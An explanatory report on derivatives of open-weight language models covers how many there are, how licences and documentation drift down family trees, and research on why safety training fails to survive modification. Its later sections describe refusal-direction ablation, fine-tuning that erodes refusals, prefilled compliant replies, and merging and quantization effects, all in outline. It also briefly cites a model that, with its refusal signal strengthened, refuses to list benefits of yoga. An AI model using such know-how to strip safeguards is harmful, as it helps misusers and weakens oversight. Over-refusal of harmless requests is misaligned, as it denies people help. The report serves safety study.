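# Derivative models after an open-weight release: independent decisions, removed safety training and the releaser's responsibility

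## What happens to a model once its weights are public?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whatever the terms of its licence. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published language models this way. People who download one can alter it and publish the result, called a derivative model. The original releaser is the organisation that trained the first model and published its weights. It usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it. Whether a derivative still refuses them depends on how its maker altered the model, and in practice the maker needs nobody's permission to do so.

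### Weights and the two stages of training

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts these numbers whenever the network makes a mistake. After training, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, and they are just a file. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion parameters, and its file takes up roughly 61 gibibytes, which fits on a memory stick.

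Developers produce that file in two stages. In the main training run, called pre-training, the network learns language, facts and skills from trillions of fragments of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than the largest open-weight models, but its main run still took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip.

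Post-training follows and needs much less computing. The developer trains the network further on chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, until it behaves like a useful assistant. This stage includes safety training, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse such requests at this stage, having already filtered hazardous biological material out of the text for the main training run. Filtering limits the knowledge a model acquires, whereas safety training leaves that knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it.

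Safety training makes further changes to the model's existing weights rather than adding a separate safety component. Anyone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped.

### What the releaser gives up

Most people use AI models through a company's website or its application programming interface (API), the channel by which other software sends requests. The weights stay on the company's machines. This lets the company check who its users are, monitor what they do, limit how much they use and block them at any time, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). It can also run separate filters over requests and answers. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can easily disable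 them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, so this claim does not come from opponents of open release. It is still slightly too strong, because whatever the developer kept out of the training data also stays out after release.

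The releaser also loses the ability to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If a similar fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file and published a better one, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

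Microsoft (2025) published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code because people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. Users had uploaded a backup copy the day before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from the large hosting sites still puts a real obstacle in front of casual misusers. Removal does not affect copies that people have stored at home or uploaded elsewhere.

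Finally, the developer loses control over changes to the model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes how OpenAI lets customers adapt some of its closed models, but only on its own servers and under rules about the data they may use. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can override safeguards through such services too, but the company at least has a record of the job and can close the account. When the weights have been downloaded, the developer may never learn that someone changed the model. It also cannot push a repair out to users, because a corrected version helps only those who choose to download it.

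Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, which is why many specialists avoid calling them "open source". Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can therefore adjust such a model but cannot rebuild it. The makers of derivatives depend on the original releaser for the main training run, which they get for free.

Developers publish weights so that others can run, adapt and study the model themselves. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, speakers of a small language can adapt it to that language, and researchers can study its internals. These uses depend on the same freedom that lets someone else remove the safety training.

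### Four ways to make a derivative

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, sorts derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions in its guide to *Model Cards*, the description pages that accompany uploads. These four types differ a good deal in what they alter and in how much they require of the maker.

A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on a comparatively small dataset, such as legal contracts or conversations in Welsh. The training can change any of the weights. The maker chooses the examples, how long to train, and what to test afterwards. Fine-tuning takes some programming skill and more memory than running the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest models, Solaiman and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes of memory. A top data-centre chip in early 2025 had 80 to 141 gigabytes, so the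 work requires a professional team with rented machines. Small models need a small fraction of this memory, and a skilled individual can fine-tune one on a single machine.

An adapter has a similar effect to a fine-tune but takes fewer resources to make. The maker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra parameters, which change the model's behaviour when loaded with it. The maker has the same choices as with a fine-tune, and can also choose whether to publish the small file by itself or merge it into a full copy of the model. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends that beginners working on one of Google's Gemma models publish the small file, which suggests that making an adapter takes little skill. Most derivatives of models that generate text, images or other media rely on adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All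 the World's Models* (2025).

Merging involves no training. The maker takes two or more models and combines their weights. The simplest method, which *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) calls "souping", is to average the numbers in the same position, so the parent models must share a layout. The maker doesn't need to collect a dataset, and mainly decides which parents to use and in what proportions. If one parent has its safety training and the other has lost it, nobody can reliably predict from the proportions alone how the merged model will respond to a harmful request, so somebody has to test it.

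Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model smaller and somewhat less capable. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 46 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight and 21 at 4 bits, according to its developer, Google. That is roughly the difference between needing a data-centre chip and needing a good gaming card. Original releasers also quantize their models. OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its weights already at about 4 bits, and Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a text-only version that runs in under a gigabyte. Outsiders quantize models whose makers have not. Existing software makes the work largely mechanical, and the main decisions are which models are worth quantizing and how far to compress them.

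### Derivatives of derivatives

A fine-tune is also a downloadable file, so other people can fine-tune, merge or quantize it again. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the resulting structure as a model tree, whose root is not a fine-tune and whose other models each have exactly one parent. Merged models don't fit this definition because they have two or more parents, but "family tree" is still the common name.

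A model's family tree can run several generations deep. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the tree of a language model in IBM's Granite series. IBM's model had eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own, but the tree grew to 146 derivatives over five generations.

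An invented family of models illustrates who makes each decision. Suppose a company publishes a safety-trained model called Alder, and five strangers each download Alder or a model derived from it.

| Decision | Model published | Made from | What the maker decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder-Clinic, a fine-tune | Alder | A hospital technician trains it on clinical notes, checks that its summaries are accurate, and never tests its refusals |
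| 2 | Alder-Free, a fine-tune | Alder | A crime novelist removes the safety training on purpose, because the refusals get in the way of the plot |
| 3 | Alder-Blend, a merge | Alder-Clinic and Alder-Free | A student wants the medical knowledge of one and the prose of the other, and tests only those |
| 4 | Alder, 4-bit | Alder | A volunteer who converts popular models for laptops converts this one |
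| 5 | Alder-Free, 4-bit | Alder-Free | The same volunteer sees that Alder-Free is popular too, and converts it |
| 6 | Alder-Blend, 4-bit | Alder-Blend | An office worker shrinks the merge to fit a home computer and shares the file |

Of the five people, only the novelist set out to remove safety training, but four of the six derivatives are the novelist's Alder-Free or descend from it. The technician doesn't know that the hospital's fine-tune now makes up half of Alder-Blend. Neither the company nor the novelist can recall a released model. If the company corrects a fault in Alder, all six derivatives stay as they are, and if the novelist deletes Alder-Free, its three descendants remain online.

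Outsiders may not even be able to draw the table, because on Hugging Face the uploader fills in the parent model's name. *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes a way to check parentage from the weights, describes the existing records as resting "almost entirely on the honor system". The student could publish Alder-Blend and name only the clinical parent.

### Three kinds of decision

The six decisions fall into three kinds according to what happens to the safety training, though they look alike from outside because each ends with a new file on a website.

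The novelist decided to remove the safety training. People who do this have judged that the model is better without it, for reasons that may be harmless or malicious. The result is a safety-stripped model, which its publisher often labels "uncensored".

The technician and the student each changed a model without checking what happened to its refusals, and their models may have kept all, some or none of their safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that even well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident during fine-tuning and fail to notice. Neither the technician nor the student made a judgement about safety training, so an appeal to conscience would do little, but a quick test of refusals, run by default, might help a lot.

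The volunteer and the office worker decided to republish a model as they found it, in a form that was easier to run. (Quantizing alters the weights a little, so strictly speaking they also made an unchecked change.) Republishing is probably not the least important of the three decisions, though it can look that way. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users don't need to make difficult changes themselves when a more capable group can remove a model's safety training once and release the result for everyone. But if that model only runs on a rack of data-centre chips, few people will use it until somebody shrinks it.

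These kinds of change differ in who could be persuaded to act otherwise, what would persuade them, and how many people it takes. Unchecked changes matter in proportion to how many people make them, whereas one competent removal of safety training may be enough for everyone who wants the result, provided others spread it. This is why the number of people deciding independently has attracted attention, and why the situation can be compared to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of many people can do it alone.

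When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that others would "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe". Alder had five people making such decisions. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026, according to the platform's figures, quoted by Constellation Research. How does a release affect safety and the original releaser's responsibility when it lets thousands of people make these decisions without consulting the releaser or one another?

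## How many derivative models are there, and what do the counts show?

Hugging Face reports on its own platform every few months, most recently in Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), published on 30 November 2026. According to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), the platform now holds more than three million public models. More than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, more than from any other family.

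Earlier editions show how the count has grown. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. The Summer edition of 14 August gave the Qwen total of about 151,000 mentioned earlier, and 82,506 for Google, the runner-up, as quoted by Constellation Research. It also reported that people had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year. At that rate the total would reach 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November, so the Fall figure is about as expected.

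This steady rate is a little surprising, because interest in any one open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to the Spring report. But Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and people keep altering them between launches. A releaser that wanted to monitor what others made from its models would have to continue beyond the first couple of months.

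None of these totals covers the derivatives of every family. A partial sum, from a point between the Spring and Summer reports, is about 424,000 derivatives for the twenty organisations whose models had the most. Qwen and Google accounted for almost half of these.

### Adapters, fine-tunes and quantized copies

At that same point, the derivatives of five developers' models divided by type like this:

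| Original releaser | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 | 38,823 |
| Meta | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 | 38,818 |
| DeepSeek | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 460 | 7,439 |

About 70% of the Qwen derivatives were adapters, which take the least compute to train. The mix varies considerably with what the original model does and how big it is. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and 97% of the derivatives of its models were adapters, most of which probably make the generator produce a particular visual style or character. DeepSeek's best-known models are too large for ordinary machines, and nearly a quarter of their derivatives were quantized copies, compared with 7% for Qwen.

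The same data include no merges for any organisation. This must be a gap in the records, since people publish merges on Hugging Face and label them as merges. Some may have been classified as "other".

The column for quantized copies also looks too low. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the Summer report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers. That is about 19,000 more than the table shows. Growth can't explain the whole difference, because the Qwen family gained only about 17,000 derivatives of all types between the two counts. Two causes seem likely: people often convert somebody's fine-tune instead of Alibaba's own release, and many of them may not label the result as quantized.

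Alibaba published only 54 of those 28,531 conversions. Outsiders published the rest, which fit Qwen models onto home computers, and they are publishing more. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) on the Summer report, says the number of repositories (the platform's word for pages that each hold one upload) grew over seven months by 21.5% for models in general and 464% for those that declare the GGUF software.

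Even by the table's figures, more than nine in ten Qwen derivatives are adapters or fine-tunes, which are made by further training. Their makers could have weakened the safety training without noticing, as the hospital technician in the Alder example might have. Counts by type don't show how many did, because they don't record whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Refusal also doesn't apply to some Qwen models, such as text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers for use in search.

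### The shape of the family trees

The most detailed study of how these models are related is by Laufer and colleagues, who took a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Each upload comes with metadata, short labels for things like its licence, languages and task. One label can name a parent model and how the maker altered it. The researchers collected these labels for every model and linked each named parent to its children to reconstruct the trees. They also downloaded about 1.25 million model cards.

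Many of the trees are broad and shallow, with one model at the top and many direct children. There is still a fair amount of further branching, and a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Fine-tunes are much more likely than adapters or quantized copies to have children of their own. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The breadth is mildly good news for the original releaser. If most makers start from the releaser's own file, they at least begin with whatever the releaser managed to build into it. In a line 40 generations long, by contrast, the last maker depends on the care taken by the 39 makers before them.

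Information about a model is also lost as it passes down the tree. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues ranked the twenty most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible went down the ranking. They found that 84% did, compared with about half if the changes had been random. Licences with restrictions came first in the ranking and permissive ones later. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the Gemma agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition.

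Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Much the same pattern could also arise from carelessness, if people uploading a model pick the licence they know best. Either way, someone who downloads the grandchild of a restricted model may see no sign of the restrictions.

Derivatives also have less documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derivatives have a card labeled as automatically generated. A student choosing two models to merge would often find nothing about how either one handles harmful requests.

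Laufer and colleagues measured "genetic" similarity by comparing models' labels and descriptions, without running the models. They found that two children of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. But two fine-tunes with identical labels could behave very differently when asked for something dangerous. The study's family trees are also smaller than the families people usually have in mind, because developers often list each size of a model as a separate original with its own tree.

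### Why counts of the same family differ

In August 2026, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to a company statement quoted in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face had published a figure of 151,448 the day before. Both figures could be right, since there are at least two possible explanations for the difference.

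The first is to define a derivative more loosely. In its Spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The looser total was about 1.8 times the stricter one. If that ratio still held in August, the looser count would have been roughly 268,000 on Hugging Face alone.

Part of the difference may come from how the platform counts derivatives of derivatives. Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives in the Summer report, after Qwen and Google. It is a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized form or ready for fine-tuning. Many of its uploads are Qwen models, and a fine-tuned version of one of these seems to count towards Unsloth's total, even though it is also a derivative of a Qwen model.

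The other way is to look beyond Hugging Face. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) points out that the platform's figures leave out other sites, including ModelScope in China. eWeek gives this as the reason for a gap in downloads, but it would apply to derivatives too. By the arithmetic above, other sites would need to supply only about 32,000 more derivatives to reach Alibaba's figure, and some of those could be copies of models that are also on Hugging Face.

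This is a reconstruction, and Alibaba may have counted differently. The company has a reason to prefer the larger number because, as Rai notes, people now treat derivative counts as one measure of who is ahead in the AI race between the United States and China. The stricter figure seems best for most purposes, though a looser but still reasonable definition could nearly double it.

Other errors affect every family and make the published totals too low. A derivative is missing from the tree if its maker leaves the parent label blank. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, and missing cards were far more common among models with no recorded relatives. Some of those models are presumably unlabelled derivatives. The totals also leave out models that people alter and keep private, and companies must use a good many of these.

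But one person can account for many entries. The volunteer in the Alder example made two of the six derivatives, and someone who publishes a model at several levels of compression can add an entry for each. When Hugging Face counted scientific datasets for its Fall report, it had to correct for a handful of accounts that uploaded in bulk. Software also adds entries. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, including datasets and applications, came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent in September 2026. A person presumably started most of these agents but may not have considered each upload separately.

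The studies also provide little check on one another. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, takes its download figures and its links between models from Hugging Face's public data, and Laufer and colleagues took their links from the same source. If makers systematically fail to label a certain kind of derivative, all of these counts will omit it.

### Publishing and use

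Most published models have hardly any users. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the Summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The platform had 2.96 million models at the time, so that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories.

The Spring report had put the proportion with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. That left over a million of more than two million models with at least 200 downloads each, whereas the Summer figure leaves only about 426,000. New uploads can't explain this drop, because a model's lifetime download total doesn't go down. Unless people deleted popular models in enormous numbers, Hugging Face must have measured the two figures differently. Both reports show that downloads are very concentrated. In the spring, the top 200 models received 49.6% of them. *Model statistics of the 50 most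 downloaded entities on Hugging Face* finds a similar concentration among publishers, with fifty accounts receiving about 80% of downloads.

I don't think the figures show that almost all derivatives are irrelevant to safety, mainly because of the models at the top of the ranking.

 

The most downloaded models are mostly small, old components that run inside other software. Thirteen of the top 25 date from 2022 and none from 2026. One text-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A chat model with 50,000 downloads makes up a tiny share of these totals, but those downloads could matter quite a lot if the model will help with any request.

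Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, as Hugging Face acknowledges, while a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers. Published totals are also inconsistent. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of weekly downloads by Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face recorded almost as many, 2.045 billion, for Qwen alone in the first seven months of 2026. Use has certainly grown, but such a large difference in the rate of downloads suggests that the two sources also count them differently.

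The study is more useful for showing who publishes the models that people download. Hugging Face's Spring report uses its data to show that developers with no company or institution behind them received 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and at times more than half. Many of these individuals and small groups quantize, adapt and republish models that others trained. The Spring report credits them with steering "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". Independent developers' share of downloads is only a rough guide to the share for derivatives, since some of these developers train models from scratch and some companies publish derivatives. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were fine-tunes, conversions or other adaptations of Chinese models.

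GGUF downloads are a more direct measure of derivative use. People download about 39.6 million GGUF copies of Qwen models a month, nearly twice as many as of Gemma and more than five times as many as of Llama. Developers outside Alibaba made almost all of the Qwen files, but Alibaba's own 54 may well be among the most popular, so the outside developers' share of downloads could be much smaller than their share of files.

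"Thousands of deciders" is an accurate and probably cautious description of the people who publish derivatives. Nobody has reported how many separate people published the 170,000 Qwen derivatives, but even an average of fifty per account would mean 3,400 accounts for one model family on one platform. Only some of these people made a decision about safety training, and researchers who count safety-stripped models have to search for those models separately.

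The phrase is misleading as a description of use. Most downloads go to models from a few dozen accounts, and almost nobody downloads a typical derivative. An obscure fine-tune can still matter if an account with a large following converts it. The downloads then go to the converted copy, and the original may never reach 200. In the Alder example, the novelist's own upload could have few downloads even if the volunteer's 4-bit version of it spread widely.

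## Why does safety training so often fail to survive modification?

The evidence on whether derivatives still refuse harmful requests comes mostly from experiments, because counts of derivatives don't record this. Researchers alter a safety-trained model in one of the ways that makers of derivatives do, then compare its answers to harmful requests before and after. They find that some changes greatly weaken the model's tendency to refuse and others hardly affect it. A model can lose this tendency and still be useful because safety training mostly affects whether it answers, and has much less effect on what it knows.

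### Refusal and knowledge

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their versions from before post-training, in varying proportions. Adding more of the earlier version lowered the models' safety scores on a test of toxic writing, but Qwen's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62% across the whole range. Post-training had changed how the model behaved but barely changed this knowledge.

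Refusal is also easier to remove than most of what a model learns. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research. One is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply, and another is that it depends on a small part of the network. A third is that further training tends to pull a model back towards its behaviour after pre-training, which involved vastly more data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this last property "elasticity" and defines a model as elastic if a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can more or less reverse the alignment.

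A model writes its reply a word or so at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost most of their refusals. In one version, starting every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 60% to 2%. In another version, which had received less safety training, the share fell from 86% to 35%.

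A few words of apology can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so the models must still have been able to distinguish them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Someone can therefore suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. Guo and colleagues found that, in their damaged model, the refusal signal still grew as a harmful request passed through the layers, but the compliance signal now grew earlier and ended up larger. Training on just ten examples of proper refusals brought harmful answers back down to zero.

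### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known finding about how refusal works. In each of the 13 open chat models studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refusal depended largely on a single "direction" in the model's internal activity.

A direction here is a combination of numbers, something like the colour cast in a photograph. A digital photo stores a red, a green and a blue number for every dot, and an orange cast means more red and less blue across the whole picture. Software can remove the cast without changing what the picture shows. As it runs, a language model produces thousands of numbers in each layer instead of three, and one combination of them is strong when the model is about to refuse.

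When Arditi and colleagues suppressed that combination, the models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the combination is called refusal-direction ablation, or "abliteration" among hobbyists.

The effect was stronger in some models than in others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to about 80%. The altered Llama 2 models did so for 4% to 23% of the requests when Meta's default instructions accompanied each one, and for 61% to 80% without those instructions. The instructions offer little protection when the weights are open, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

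*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each. Yet strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. "A single direction" was probably too simple a description of how models represent refusal, but the practical conclusion that changing one direction can weaken refusal has held up fairly well.

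This kind of suppression does not remove refusals from every model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after it, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Llama 3.3 lost many of its refusals, while Qwen3 lost none. Models that had learned only a narrow style of refusing were the most fragile. Those with several safety measures built into pre-training held up better, which suggests that a releaser can make removal harder in advance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that removal had become harder in some pairs but not in others.

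### Refusing less, complying more and being more capable

Studies measure the loss of safety training in different ways, which affects what their results mean. The simplest measure is how often a model refuses, which some researchers estimate by searching replies for phrases like "I cannot". A stricter measure is how often the reply does what the request asked. Neither shows whether the reply would help anyone cause harm, because a model can agree to a request and then give useless instructions.

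Removing a model's refusals can make it much more compliant without making it much more capable. Young cites an experiment in which refusal-direction ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a set of security tasks only from 46% to 50%. In another study that Young cites, altered coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Removing refusals gives a user access to the abilities a model already has, which may be limited in a weak model.

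Even refusal and compliance are hard to count. Agnihotri and colleagues found that searching for stock phrases overstates refusals, because it also counts answers that include a disclaimer but go on to help. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had an automatic judge and a person assess the same kind of replies from one small model. The judge's labels implied that 21% of replies were harmful, while the person's labels implied 38%. Much of the difference came from replies in which the model had begun to comply when it reached the length limit. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and the change in a percentage within one study is usually more informative than the percentage itself.

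### Losing refusals by accident: fine-tuning

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples could degrade a model's safety training, and that even harmless data did so. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the loss from harmless data in such studies as partial.

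More recent experiments have found larger losses. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and measured how many harmful requests each one then answered:

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 75% | 71% | 2% | 45% |
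| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7% | 64% | 58% | 5% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples undid most of the safety training when it could change every weight. Choosing examples that conflicted less with safety training reduced the damage, but the models still answered more than half of harmful requests. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help much. After 10,000 additional safety examples, the models answered no harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples raised the share they answered to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen.

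Adapters preserved safety training far better, at least with little data. This is mildly reassuring, given that about 70% of Qwen derivatives are adapters. But Llama's adapter had lost a good deal of its safety training by 5,000 examples, and many makers use more than that.

These figures probably overstate what happens in practice, because fine-tuning all the weights damaged the models considerably. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, Llama's score fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. A maker who ran any test on the model trained on 5,000 examples would be unlikely to publish it. The model trained on 100 examples is more worrying, because it was still fairly capable and somebody might well have shared it.

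Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by changing how a model reasons. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmless mathematical reasoning, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example that the researchers traced sentence by sentence, the model's internal signal of harm started high but weakened as it wrote out its reasoning, and it then gave a harmful answer. A maker who tested only whether the model's maths had improved would miss this problem.

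Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a dozen models published on Hugging Face, from two families and all with one to two billion parameters. They scored each model out of 100 on several abilities and compared it with the safety-trained original. The eight models in the Llama family scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. One of the eight was Meta's version from before post-training, which isn't a derivative of the chat model, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. The four Qwen derivatives scored slightly higher than the original on average.

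Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Llama derivative lost 14 points and another gained 6. Among the Qwen derivatives, changes ranged from a 13-point loss to an 18-point gain, but the model that gained 18 also did 30 points worse at accepting harmless requests. It had become more reluctant in general, which most people wouldn't call safer. The drop in general knowledge and reasoning was more consistent, at around 9 points in both families.

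So published derivatives seem to lose much less safety than the worst laboratory cases, but the sample is too small and selective to say how much less. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some whose makers had deliberately weakened their safety. One of these, whose maker had removed its refusals, scored only 2 points below the original on safety, so a derivative's label is not a reliable guide to its behavior.

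### Merging

A merged model can inherit the faults of either parent. In *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they transferred a parent's poor safety behaviour along with its expertise. Newer results suggest that this depends on which models are merged.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged a safe model with an unsafe one, and the results refused harmful requests almost as often as the safe model. Both were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B. One refused 88% of harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. The other, which they had trained to grade how harmful medical requests were, refused fewer than 1%. They merged the two in equal parts by four methods, and every merged model refused between 81% and 85%.

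This seems to be because the refusing parent's fine-tuning had changed its weights four to five times as much as the other parent's, and the larger change dominated. The refusing parent had learned from about 262,000 examples and the other from 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on 9,000 examples as well, it refused 77% of the requests by itself, but the merged models refused between 29% and 69%. The proportions alone are therefore a poor guide, because the result also depends on how far each parent has moved from their common ancestor and on the merging method.

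The experiment also showed that refusing harmful requests is different from recognising them. The medical parent graded requests correctly 77% of the time. None of the four merged models exceeded 13%, which is worse than guessing among the four grades. A safety check that counted only refusals would have passed all four, even though they had lost the parent's ability to grade requests.

Larger models show smaller or more manageable effects. *ReasonAny* (2026) merged a reasoning model with a safety-trained one at 14 billion parameters. Two common methods raised the score for harmful answers from the safety-trained parent's 1.10 to about 2.5, while a more careful method kept it at 1.10. *LED-Merging* (2025) started with a version of Llama 3 8B specialised for programming, which answered 61% of harmful requests, compared with 22% for the safety-trained model. A merge designed to protect safety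 lowered the rate to 15%. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging can also recover some of the safety lost in fine-tuning, by blending the fine-tuned model with the version from before, but the maker has to know that safety was lost.

### Quantization

Evidence is mixed on whether rounding a model's weights, which changes all of them slightly, weakens its refusals. The effect depends a good deal on the format the weights are rounded to.

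Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the model refused 11 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests while its writing quality stayed about the same or improved. Volunteers who convert models would miss these cases, because they tend to check whether the output still reads well. Seven of the ten used one of two 4-bit formats, and the other three used heavier compression of 2 or 3 bits. The worst case was a Llama model with a billion parameters.

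Converting a model to the most common 4-bit version of GGUF, the format for home computers, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in each of the six models. Kaya also found no significant change from this conversion in the two models tested. These results matter more for everyday use than the alarming ones, because so much of the conversion that outsiders do is to GGUF.

Other 4-bit formats did affect Kaya's models, though not always for the worse. Llama 3.2 3B answered 45% of disguised harmful requests at full precision and 35% after conversion, partly because it refused more requests that looked like tricks, including harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 3B became less safe when the test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, continuing into harmful content 24% of the time, up from 18%. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

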